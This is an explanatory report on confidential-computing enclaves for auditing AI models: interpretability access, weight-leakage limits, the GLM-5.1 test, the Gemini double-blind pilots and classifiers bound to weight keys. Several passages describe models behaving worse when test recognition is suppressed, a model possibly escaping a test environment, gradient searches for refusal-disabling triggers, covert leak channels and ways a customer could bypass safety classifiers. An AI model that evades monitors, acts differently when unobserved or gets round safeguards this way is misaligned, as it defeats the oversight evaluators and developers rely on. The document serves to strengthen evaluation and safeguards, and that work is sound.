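Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a way to provide some of this access inside an enclave. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), the think tank's white paper proposes four kinds of access: activation capture, steering, expert-routing analysis and input gradients.

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. In a language model, each layer reads a long list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Activation capture copies this list at one or more layers. An evaluator can collect activations from replies it knows to be honest or deceptive, train a small classifier called a probe to tell them apart, and run the probe on new replies. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes honest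 replies from deceptive ones, but not whether the model uses that information.

Steering helps to settle that question by changing the activations and watching what the model does. If *h* is the residual stream at some layer and *v* is a direction associated with recognising a test, the evaluator replaces *h* with

*h′ = h + αv*

where a negative *α* suppresses the recognition and a positive one strengthens it. Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. A large enough change will disrupt any model, so the evaluator should also try random directions of the same size to see whether *v* has a special effect.

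Expert-routing analysis applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. An evaluator could record which experts handle questions about pathogens before and after the developer claims to have removed that knowledge. If the routes are the same, the evaluator has reason to examine the claim more closely. Matching routes don't prove that the knowledge survived, because they show only which experts ran, not what they computed.

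Input gradients measure how sensitive an output is to each part of the prompt. Let *x* be the numerical form of the prompt and *s(x)* a score such as the model's tendency to refuse. For a small change *δ*,

*s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ*

where ∇*s*(*x*) is the gradient. Large entries mark the words that matter most to the refusal. An evaluator can also follow the gradient to look for a hidden trigger phrase that switches the refusal off. Since real prompts consist of whole words and the approximation holds only for small changes, the evaluator has to run any phrase it finds to see whether it works.

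### How the proposed architecture works

Letting evaluators run any code they like inside the enclave would also give them access to the model's weights. Researchers using PyTorch, a standard library for running neural networks, usually read activations by attaching a hook, a small function that runs whenever a given layer does. PyTorch passes the hook the whole layer, including its weights, so a dishonest evaluator could write a hook that copies the weights instead of the activations.

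*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, puts an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface between the evaluator and the model. According to the paper, the interface exposes analytical signals without revealing raw parameters. The evaluator requests a signal but never handles the layer that produces it. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, already takes requests in roughly this form. A user sends a prompt with extra settings to request the residual stream or supply a steering vector. However, the tool was built for fast research by people who already have the model's weights, so it would need separate protection against a hostile user.

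Developers would also have to agree on which signals to allow. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, matches types of access to the risks they create and calls for common access tiers.

An interface that never returns weights can still return enough to work them out. In a very simple model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, *s = w · x*, the gradient with respect to *x* is *w*, so a single gradient request returns every weight. Activations can leak weights too. If a layer multiplies its input by a *d × d* matrix, someone who sees *d* linearly independent inputs and the corresponding outputs can solve for the whole matrix. Recovering weights is much harder in large models, which have many non-linear layers, but an evaluator might still be able to steal the model through its requests.

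This is why the architecture also has a governed egress pipeline, which limits what leaves the enclave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also lists constrained input and output channels as an element of confidential computing for AI. OpenMined, which develops software for working with private data and now employs Tlaie to lead its AI audit work, describes the permitted output as "bounded, signed results." For example, if an evaluator wants to know how often a deception probe fires, the probe could run inside the enclave. The pipeline could then check that the output is a single number, round it to two digits, subtract the output's size from an agreed allowance, record the release and sign it.

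In a double-blind evaluation, the checks on each release have to run automatically inside the enclave, using rules that both sides have read beforehand. If the developer's staff inspected each release instead, they would catch some tricks that automatic rules miss, but they could also see pieces of the secret questions.

The ICML paper presents a formal threat model and three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. In any of them, the party that physically hosts the machine has the best opportunity to cheat. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels from the scope of its confidential computing protections, and notes that the operator can always switch the machine off.

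If the developer hosts the machine, the weights stay on its premises, but the evaluator has to trust the developer not to attack the hardware to read the questions, or cut the power when a test goes badly. If the evaluator hosts it, the developer has to worry about physical attacks on its weights. If a cloud company hosts it, neither of them has physical access to the hardware, but each has to trust the company not to help the other.

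According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is production-ready, but the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested. The paper proposes a pilot facility. But in 2025 ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warned that confidential computing is very difficult to use securely and that the field lacked mature software for linking attestation to the delivery of secrets. A pilot would therefore have to test attested key release as thoroughly as the instrumentation layer.

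### The GLM-5.1 test

Pour Demain tested part of the idea on GLM-5.1, a mixture-of-experts model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and used vLLM-Lens to read the model's activations. The enclave ran on Tinfoil Containers, a commercial product sold by Tinfoil, and McCann-Sayles and Verma published the measurements on that company's blog.

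The test shows that existing interpretability software can run on a very large model inside an enclave. Pour Demain also demonstrated the access controls from its white paper. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no confidential weights at risk, and the demonstration was not an adversarial test of the controls. *vLLM-Lens* works only on the residual stream, so it supports activation capture and steering but not expert routing or input gradients.

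The H200's multi-GPU mode has another weakness that matters more for a secret model, which is that it doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs. A model split across eight GPUs constantly sends partial results over those links, where a host with the right equipment could try to read them.

The blog post compares three configurations, each with confidential mode off and on:

| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
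|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary vLLM, CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM, CUDA Graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM-Lens, CUDA Graphs off | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The post's text gives GLM-5.1's slowdown as 33–38%, but its table labels only 6.7% and 33.4% as GLM-5.1 results. The 38.3% figure and the timings in seconds seem to be for another model, which the post doesn't name.

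Most of the increase in the slowdown comes from turning off CUDA Graphs. For each token, the CPU has to send the GPU hundreds or thousands of commands. vLLM, the program that runs the model, normally uses CUDA Graphs to record this sequence once and replay it with a single command. Replaying the recording skips the Python hooks that copy out activations, so vLLM-Lens has to turn the feature off. The CPU then sends every command separately, which is called eager mode.

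Eager mode is slower on any machine, and confidential mode slows it further by adding a delay to every command, as in the Blackwell tests described earlier. The GPU can't read the CPU's encrypted memory directly, so the CPU copies encrypted data and commands to a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts them. Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed because its memory and processing cores need no extra encryption.

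In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that confidential computing raised the time to launch one operation on NVIDIA's newer B300 from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. If a token needs 500 launches and none of the extra time overlaps with other work, eager mode adds about 9.3 milliseconds per token. A replayed graph needs one launch and adds less than 0.02 milliseconds. On Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, the launch time only roughly doubled.

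The percentages also understate how much slower this kind of evaluation is than ordinary use of the model. For the unnamed model, a confidential run with vLLM-Lens took 2.168 seconds, about 4.9 times as long as the 0.445 seconds for an ordinary run without the enclave or vLLM-Lens. Instrumentation alone would have raised the time to 1.567 seconds, so the enclave accounts for 0.60 of the 1.72 extra seconds, or about 35%.

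vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than ordinary vLLM in its developers' own benchmark, which ran 1,000 prompts through a 30-billion-parameter model. Running many prompts together probably kept the GPU busy enough to hide much of the delay from separate commands. As another improvement, McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the layers with hooks in eager mode and leaving the others on CUDA Graphs. Nobody had yet built this when they wrote.

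Even without these improvements, the delay is tolerable for many tests. vLLM-Lens ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with GLM-5, a model of almost the same size, in 5 minutes and 43 seconds. The run used 20 GPUs across five machines, without an enclave. A 33% slowdown would bring the time to just under eight minutes, though the five machines would first need a secure way to work as one enclave.

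### Comparing this with ordinary serving

NVIDIA reports much smaller losses for ordinary serving. In its own 2026 tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs, confidential mode lowered throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%. The tests used a version of SGLang, another program for running models, that was modified for confidential mode. They started at four simultaneous requests, so they didn't cover a single user waiting for one answer.

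The slowdown in that case can be much larger. Verma and Drean, who also write for Tinfoil, ran the Kimi K2.6 model on eight B300 GPUs using ordinary vLLM. Confidential mode increased the time per generated token by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 simultaneous requests with long prompts. With software adapted to confidential mode, the increase was about 1% in some of their tests. Phala, another confidential computing company, reports performance losses on a B300 of 13 to 22% for dense models and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models.

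The newer part of Pour Demain's results is the measurement of overhead with interpretability tools attached. OpenMined has advertised the results as the first public measurements of their kind and says that nobody had previously measured the overhead of putting a giant model in secure hardware. That is too strong for confidential GPUs in general, because *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) had already reported overheads below 7% for most typical queries.

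Evaluators can save a lot of time by sending prompts in large batches. But researchers exploring a model by hand often change one prompt at a time and look at the result, and confidential mode handles this pattern worst. Capturing activations from many layers could add to the delay because the data has to cross the same slow path from GPU to CPU. In the Tinfoil measurements, the hooks themselves added only a few percentage points of overhead.

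Apollo also wants evaluators to be able to fine-tune models, for example to check whether a little training brings back a dangerous ability. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode reduced training throughput by 18 to 32%. A developer would have to decide separately whether to let the evaluator keep a fine-tuned copy, which could be as sensitive as the original.

### How much can leak

The egress pipeline can put a firm upper limit on how much information about the weights leaks through a run's output. If a run always releases exactly *b* bits, there are 2^*b* possible outputs, so the output can disclose at most *b* bits about the weights, however cleverly the evaluator writes its code. Over *n* runs, the limit is *nb* bits.

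At one byte per parameter, a model with 744 billion parameters takes up 744 GB. With an allowance of 10 MB per run, copying it exactly would take at least

744,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 74,400 runs.

At ten runs a day, this would take about 20 years. A thief might settle for a rougher copy with 4 bits per parameter, which would halve the time.

An allowance of 10 MB is small for white-box work. If the residual stream has 6,000 numbers of two bytes each (a round figure for illustration), one token's activations at one layer take up 12 KB, so 10 MB holds about 830 tokens from a single layer. Probe results are far smaller. Three probes on 371 samples produce 1,113 scores, which fit into about 4.5 KB. The evaluator can get most of what it needs by running the probes inside the enclave, but it then has to choose its analysis before seeing the raw data, which makes it harder to notice anything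 unexpected.

The number of bytes leaked is a poor measure of lost trade secrets, because some valuable secrets are tiny. If an attacker has a probability *p* of guessing a secret beforehand, seeing *b* bits can raise that probability to at most 2^*b* × *p*. This limit protects a complete set of weights well, because nobody could guess them. But if a competitor has narrowed a model's design down to eight equally likely options, three bits are enough to identify the right one.

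A description of a model's number of layers, their width and the number of experts might fit into 100 bytes, so a 10 MB allowance could hold 100,000 secrets of that size. The evaluator may also learn such details without trying to steal them, since the length of an activation vector reveals the layer's width and routing records reveal which experts the model used. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. Trask and colleagues list methods that hide a model's architecture among the next steps for double-blind evaluation. A developer therefore needs to limit both what each released number can represent and how many numbers are released.

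The calculation also covers only the output that the pipeline controls. If people outside can see when a run ends, to the nearest second, and the evaluator's program can stop at any second within an hour, the program has 3,600 options and can send log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits. A program could also crash on purpose if a particular bit in the weights is 1 and finish normally if it is 0, which would disclose that bit even if the pipeline releases nothing.

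The enclave can reduce these leaks by releasing every result at a fixed time, padding it to a fixed size, and counting failed runs against the allowance. The enclave can't stop the host from cutting the power to hide a bad score, and from outside this may look like a crash. To make this easier to detect, the evaluator can require the enclave to publish an entry in a transparency log before each run, and withhold its questions until the entry appears. If the host then hides a result, the log will still have an entry for that run.

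## Field trials with proprietary models and secret tests

Pour Demain's GLM-5.1 test put no secrets at stake, since the model's weights were already public. In 2024 OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) rehearsed a double-blind evaluation, also without secrets, using public stand-ins for the model and the tests. They used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019, instead of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, instead of the institute's confidential tests. In 2026 Google went further and let two outside evaluators run secret prompts on a proprietary Gemini model inside an enclave.

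### The 2024 rehearsal

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation, and were less concerned with the enclave hardware. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server holding its real asset and a mock with the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could write test code using only the mocks, then submit it with policies on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Staff at both organisations read and signed the code.

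The two servers then sent the real assets over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. The enclave returned the results to the researcher who had started the job, then shut down.

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for running code on data that the code's author can't see, managed these steps. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists four privacy techniques besides enclaves in OpenMined's toolkit, including federated learning, which sends the code to the data, and differential privacy, which adds noise to results.

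EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, demonstrated a similar procedure for searching a developer's private training data for biological hazards. In that project, the developer reviewed the outsiders' code and decided whether to run it. The OpenMined rehearsal needed approval from both sides, because the scenario assumed that the institute also had information to keep secret.

Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also planned to judge the method by how long each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part, but they give no figure for this, and the 28 minutes exclude everything that happened before the call.

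The rehearsal also exposed some missing features. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which is harmless for a public model but unacceptable to most developers of secret ones. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues were working on deferred execution, in which the researcher's code only records the operations to run, and the enclave later runs them on a model whose structure stays hidden. They also expected new leaks in large clusters, where the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model. Participants complained about having to look at so much technical detail and wanted something like a browser's lock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read certificates.

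### How each side approves code it can't fully read

In their 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and its inference code, the program that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave, with PySyft installed.
3. Each side connects from its own computer and asks the enclave for an attestation.
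4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock of its model or test for the other to practise on. If the model has a standard interface, it is enough to name it.
5. Each side uploads its real assets and code. It can redact passages of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side downloads the other's redacted code and decides whether to approve it. A tool called syft-restrict certifies that the hidden passages call only permitted functions.
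7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

A developer may want to keep ideas in its inference code secret, but an evaluator has good reason to refuse code it can't read. The redaction deals with this problem, which the two millionaires didn't have because their program was short and they could both read all of it.

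Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking programs into their parts. A developer may keep the arrangement of its model's layers secret, but the arithmetic inside each layer isn't secret and mostly comes from open-source libraries such as PyTorch. The developer can therefore hide the arrangement as long as every function in the hidden code is on an allowlist. The list can include PyTorch's function for adding two arrays of numbers, but not functions that open a network connection or save data where another program would send it out.

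Suppose a developer's file has ten readable lines that accept a prompt, then a redacted block, then five readable lines that return a reply. The certificate for the redacted block lists matrix multiplication, addition and a few other mathematical functions. The evaluator learns that the block can only do arithmetic on the prompt and pass on the answer, but learns almost nothing about how the model works. This holds only if each name on the list still refers to the function that people reviewed. Python programs can replace one function with another while running, so the tool has to forbid that too.

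Code that the evaluator keeps secret is harder to make safe. The evaluator receives the results, so its scoring code could steal data through them without a network connection. A function that copies an array is harmless when it copies a question, but it leaks the model's weights if it copies them into the results. Trask and colleagues say that the evaluator's allowlist should exclude functions that leak intellectual property. But whether a function leaks depends largely on the data it receives, so it is safer to give the scoring code the model's replies and no access to the weights.

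### The Gemini pilots

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had tried this with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model separately. AVERI is a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January (Fortune, 2026).

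AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to the benchmark's reserve set, so no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI had representatives in the working groups that defined the benchmark's hazards, but outside suppliers provided the prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even within those groups. Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts AVERI used, and they give the benchmark's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

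Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, meant to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. The paper gives very little other detail about this second pilot.

The enclave for the AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single H100. Google streamed the weights into it, and Google's own model server answered the prompts. The set-up differed from the 2024 rehearsal in several ways:

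| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 AILuminate pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (proprietary) |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Unused AILuminate prompts (secret) |
| Host | Microsoft | Google |
| CPU protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| GPU | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100, 80 GB |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. It therefore had the full text of the replies, whereas in the paper's general diagram of the method only aggregate results leave the enclave. This meant AVERI could look into a strange reply instead of seeing only its effect on an average. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies in either pilot, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

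Nobody published a safety score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an AI policy news digest that summarises AVERI's own post on the pilot. Google has to take AVERI's grading partly on trust, because it can't look at the model's replies and dispute individual grades.

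The participants also wrote the accounts of how well the secrecy worked. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. On the evaluator's side, MINT Research quotes Brundage as saying that AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI's policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free API credits from several, including Google DeepMind.

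### Could Google have read the prompts?

Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong, given several weaknesses listed in the technical paper.

Hiding the weights from AVERI was the easy part, because the model ran in Google's own cloud and AVERI received only its replies, much as it would have through the API. The pilot didn't test whether a developer can safely put its weights on someone else's machine. The enclave mainly protected the prompts, and the weaknesses affect that protection.

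The allowlist method requires a model built entirely from functions in open-source libraries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite uses some proprietary functions, and replacing them turned out to require too much engineering for the project. Trask and colleagues therefore acknowledge that "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted the set-up.

A model has to process a prompt to answer it, so any code that runs the model may have access to decrypted prompts. Attestation doesn't help much, because it can show only that the enclave is running the same unread code that both sides approved. Google could expose the prompts by accident. Companies build logging and crash reports into the software that serves their models, and one forgotten line of code could copy prompts into a log that somebody later uses for training.

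Rewriting the model with open-source functions would fix this. An easier fix would be for readable, measured software to run Google's code in a sandbox with no network access or permanent storage. The hidden functions could then process a prompt in any way, but only the reply would leave the sandbox, encrypted for AVERI. The pilot may already have had part of this setup. Google's model server communicated through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using a network. But Trask and colleagues don't say whether anything stopped the server from opening other connections.

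A sandbox would make leaks much slower but wouldn't rule them out. Suppose the hidden code could signal one bit per second (an invented rate) by varying the GPU's workload, which the host might notice in the machine's power use. A 40-word question compresses to roughly 300 bits, so it would take about five minutes to send. This would be a strange thing for a company to do, but an evaluator that distrusts Google can't ignore it, because Google wrote the hidden code and runs the machine.

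The sandbox would depend on the enclave's operating system, Confidential Space, which AVERI, like other outsiders, couldn't rebuild because private signing keys go into it. If Google had added something to the official version that wasn't in the public source, the hashes would still have matched.

Outsiders validate Google's build process, and secretly targeting one evaluator would be awkward. A version made only for AVERI would have a different hash from everyone else's, so Google would have to either publish that hash too or give the altered version to all its customers.

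Google could fix this by building the system without signatures and attaching them afterwards as separate pieces. Outsiders could then remove the signatures and compare the rest with their own builds. If the build itself requires a key, Google could run it inside an enclave, similar to the Cambridge researchers' attestable builds.

In the pilot, Trask and colleagues relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. This is the most serious problem for an evaluator that doesn't trust Google. Their general method instead has every participant check the hardware vendor's signature for itself, so that nobody needs to trust a central verification service.

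If Google wanted to steal the prompts, it could start an ordinary machine without memory encryption and have its verification service sign a statement that the machine was a genuine Intel enclave running the approved software. An evaluator relying on that statement would find a valid signature and send its prompts to Google. Google wouldn't need Intel's help, so the usual argument that theft would require collusion between host and vendor fails here.

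The pilot's software also included NVIDIA's attestation tools, which can show that a GPU is genuine and has its protections switched on, but not what the CPU does with a prompt before it reaches the GPU.

This weakness is probably the easiest to repair. The evaluator could demand the original report signed by the Intel processor and check it against Intel's certificates. It could also use Intel's verification service, which already checks attestations from Google's machines. The 2024 rehearsal separated the roles better, since Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestations and neither owned the model or the questions.

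Google would still physically control the hardware after all these fixes, so an evaluator worried about a physical attack would need a different host.

For an evaluator mainly worried about accidental contamination, the pilot was a real improvement, because the prompts never passed through Google's ordinary API and its logs. The weaknesses matter more if the evaluator fears that Google would deliberately steal the prompts, since it still had to rely on Google's honesty at the most important points. MLCommons could show how far it trusts the arrangement by reusing the prompts on another Google model. Prompts sent through an API are usually treated as used up, which is why MLCommons keeps reserve sets and rotates them.

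### Lawyers and code reviewers take longer than the hardware

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their method at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA post about the H100 and didn't measure it in the pilot. The tests on newer GPUs showed that the real slowdown depends heavily on the software and the type of request. The slowdown matters little for a small set of prompts, since even a run that took twice as long would cost very little.

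According to the paper, the main bottleneck was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. This fits the 2024 rehearsal, where the computer was busy for only 4% of the call. The paper doesn't give the hours that the lawyers and engineers spent, so outsiders can't estimate what a second evaluation would cost or how much of the work it could reuse.

Some of the work comes from the method itself. An evaluator has to understand the other side's code before approving it, which takes some effort when the file is redacted. If the developer then updates its inference code, the measurement or the approved file changes and somebody has to review it again. This is tolerable for a one-off pilot with a model that has been on the market for a year, but it would be a nuisance in the weeks before a release, when a developer may be changing its software every day.

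Standard test programs and contracts would help, since many evaluators could then rely on the same review. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually need almost no human effort, and they compare it to a browser's lock icon, as the participants did in 2024. The comparison fits the automatic checks best, because software can check a signature, compare hashes and report the result with a simple icon. But the parties still have to decide what the test may reveal and who gets the replies, and these decisions will differ between a hate speech benchmark and a government's secret cyber test.

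More evaluators may soon face these costs. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from January 2028. AVERI supported the law, and Carly Tryens, who wrote its post on the pilot, argues that such rules call for secure audits but give little detail on how to carry them out. The law covers compliance audits, so a double-blind benchmark would be at most one part of the evidence. Even so, negotiating a new arrangement for every part of every audit would be expensive.

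MedPerf, MLCommons's platform for testing medical AI, is a precedent for sharing this work. It originally let hospitals evaluate models on patient data that never left their premises. This protects the patients, but a hospital that runs a model on its own computers could copy it. MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google product the Gemini pilots also used. A common platform should save time because institutions can agree on one process and use it for many models.

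Grading is usually easier in medical imaging. A program can compare a model's outline of a tumour with a doctor's, and the enclave can release a single number. AVERI's staff had to read free text and judge whether it was harmful, so the full replies had to leave the enclave.

### What one GPU leaves untested

Isaac and colleagues describe the tested model as "frontier class", which somewhat overstates its capability. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the fastest and cheapest model in the 2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates its preview to 17 June 2025, more than a year before Google announced the pilots. By March 2026, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) was reporting results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The weights were secret, but they were worth much less to a thief than those of Google's best model, so the pilot doesn't show that Google's security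 staff would accept the same arrangement for a flagship before its release.

The model's small size also made the job easier. An 80 GB card can hold at most about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, and fewer in practice because the model needs working memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB even at one byte each, so it would need thirteen of these cards, and NVIDIA's confidential mode can join only eight in one virtual machine.

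With several machines, the evaluator has to check an attestation from every one, because a single unverified machine could read the part of the calculation that passes through it. The evaluator also has to confirm that the connections between machines are encrypted, though encryption doesn't hide when messages travel or how large they are. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned about this timing leak in 2024, and a trial on one GPU can't provide evidence about it. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many H100 or B200 machines as their next milestone, together with the deferred execution that the 2024 team also wanted.

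The pilots involved only prompts and replies, which suits an enclave well because the model never needs to contact anything outside. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly useful for sensitive cybersecurity evaluations, but in many of these, the evaluator gives the model a computer and a target to break into, and the model may run thousands of commands over several hours. The target machines would have to be inside the protected system too, or the host could learn a great deal about the secret test by watching the traffic. The model might also try to escape from the test environment, so the enclave would have to keep the model in as well as keep outsiders out.

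Some of the technology for larger trials already exists. Google Cloud offers confidential computing on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, and its platform for Apple's private AI requests includes an open-source host stack developed with Apple. Google was evidently willing to open up more of its software for an important customer. An evaluator could ask for similar openness, but it would need a guest system it can rebuild, because the guest handles its prompts.

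A convincing trial for the largest models would need secret weights and prompts, as in the Gemini pilots, and a model at least as large as GLM-5.1. It would also need a host that belongs to neither side and an evaluator that checks the hardware vendors' signatures itself.

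## Keeping a developer's safeguards attached to a model on a customer's machines

In the Gemini pilots, the model's weights never left Google's cloud, but some customers want the weights sent to them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes growing demand from customers who insist on running valuable models on infrastructure they control, including clouds kept inside one country's borders. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) covered one such move in December.

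A developer that lets a customer run its model on the customer's own machines loses some of its protection against misuse. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of its weights, so it stays with the model. But developers also run separate classifiers that read prompts and replies and block the dangerous ones, and a customer's administrator could leave these out. With the unencrypted weights, the customer could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing. A contract can forbid both, but the developer can't see whether the customer complies.

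An enclave can enforce the contract by making the model unusable without the classifiers.

### Binding the classifiers to the key

Most of the design comes from the 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The paper never mentions safety classifiers, because its aim for models on a customer's premises is to stop the customer from copying the weights. The only change needed to add a safeguard is to put the classifiers in the software image that the developer approves.

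1. The developer and the customer agree on an image. It contains the model server, an input classifier, an output classifier and a short program that routes every message through them. The customer reviews the source and rebuilds the image.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts that key with a second one that stays on its key server, and ships both encrypted files to the customer.
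3. The customer starts the image in an enclave, which obtains the data key through attested key release. The key server also refuses any enclave in debug mode, because the customer could monitor it.
4. Each prompt goes through the input classifier, the model and the output classifier. If either classifier objects, the user gets a refusal.

A customer that deletes a classifier gets no key and is left with a very large encrypted file.

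A customer can keep the encrypted weights for years in the hope that someone breaks the encryption or steals the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about attackers stealing encrypted weights to decrypt later, and here the developer gives every customer the file. The two companies also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, so using a different key for each customer would make sense.

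The measured image has to include the classifier's settings and a hash of its weights, as well as its code. Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A customer who could raise that threshold to 1 would stop the classifier from blocking anything, without changing its code. The developer can still ship the weights encrypted, which makes it harder for the customer to search them for blind spots.

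The routing program also has to be the only way to reach the model. In the white paper's design, the enclave communicates with the host through a single predefined channel. An extra open port to the model server would let the customer skip the classifiers, and the attestation would still be valid. A bug in the code that reads incoming prompts could be worse, because an attacker might use it to run a program inside the enclave and send out the weights.

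One of the white paper's rules is that the enclave program is supposed to do nothing with the weights or prompts beyond what inference absolutely requires. Running a safeguard classifier conflicts with this rule, because a model can answer without one. A customer that accepts a classifier lets an extra program from the developer read its confidential prompts, so it will want to confirm from the source code that the classifier can only allow or block a message and can't send the text anywhere.

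### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says the standard "protects the model from the customer." The developer signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them.

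The exchange follows the usual order of attested key release, with a key broker as the key server. As Help Net Security explains, the developer can require attestation from the GPU as well as the CPU, and the broker also checks for revoked certificates. The broker encrypts the decryption key for a single launch of the enclave, so a customer can't save the broker's reply and use it after a restart.

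The conditions listed in the published account do not include a safeguard. A developer could add one by approving only images that contain its classifiers. The broker would need no new features, since it only compares measurements.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. The public demonstration is much more limited because it runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key.

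The standard comes with 91 conformance tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They check the protocol's logic using synthetic certificate roots, which stand in for the certificates that hardware vendors publish. They skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs completely.

This gap is serious for large models because their weights are held in GPU memory while they run. A broker that accepted any file labelled as a GPU attestation could pass all 91 tests. It might then release the key to a machine whose GPU protection was switched off, and the customer could read the weights from the GPU's memory. The developer needs to run its own tests on the hardware it plans to use, including cases the broker should reject, such as an image without the classifier or a GPU in ordinary mode. Even then, the broker can't distinguish a genuine attestation from one signed with a key that an attacker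 has extracted from a chip.

### A key the customer must renew every 24 hours

The Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer withdraw access when conditions change, but withdrawing it is harder once a model is running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. After that, the enclave holds the decrypted weights, so the model can keep running until somebody restarts it, even if the developer stops issuing keys.

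A lease would fix this. The key server sends the key with a signed permission that is valid for 24 hours, and the measured program erases the weights from memory if no new permission arrives before the old one expires. The customer can't remove this rule without changing the measurement.

Suppose a government ministry runs an image with version 1 of a classifier, and its enclave receives a permission at 9:00 on Monday. At 15:00 the developer learns of a phrasing that gets questions about weapons past version 1. The developer publishes a new image with version 2 and removes the old image's measurement from its approved list.

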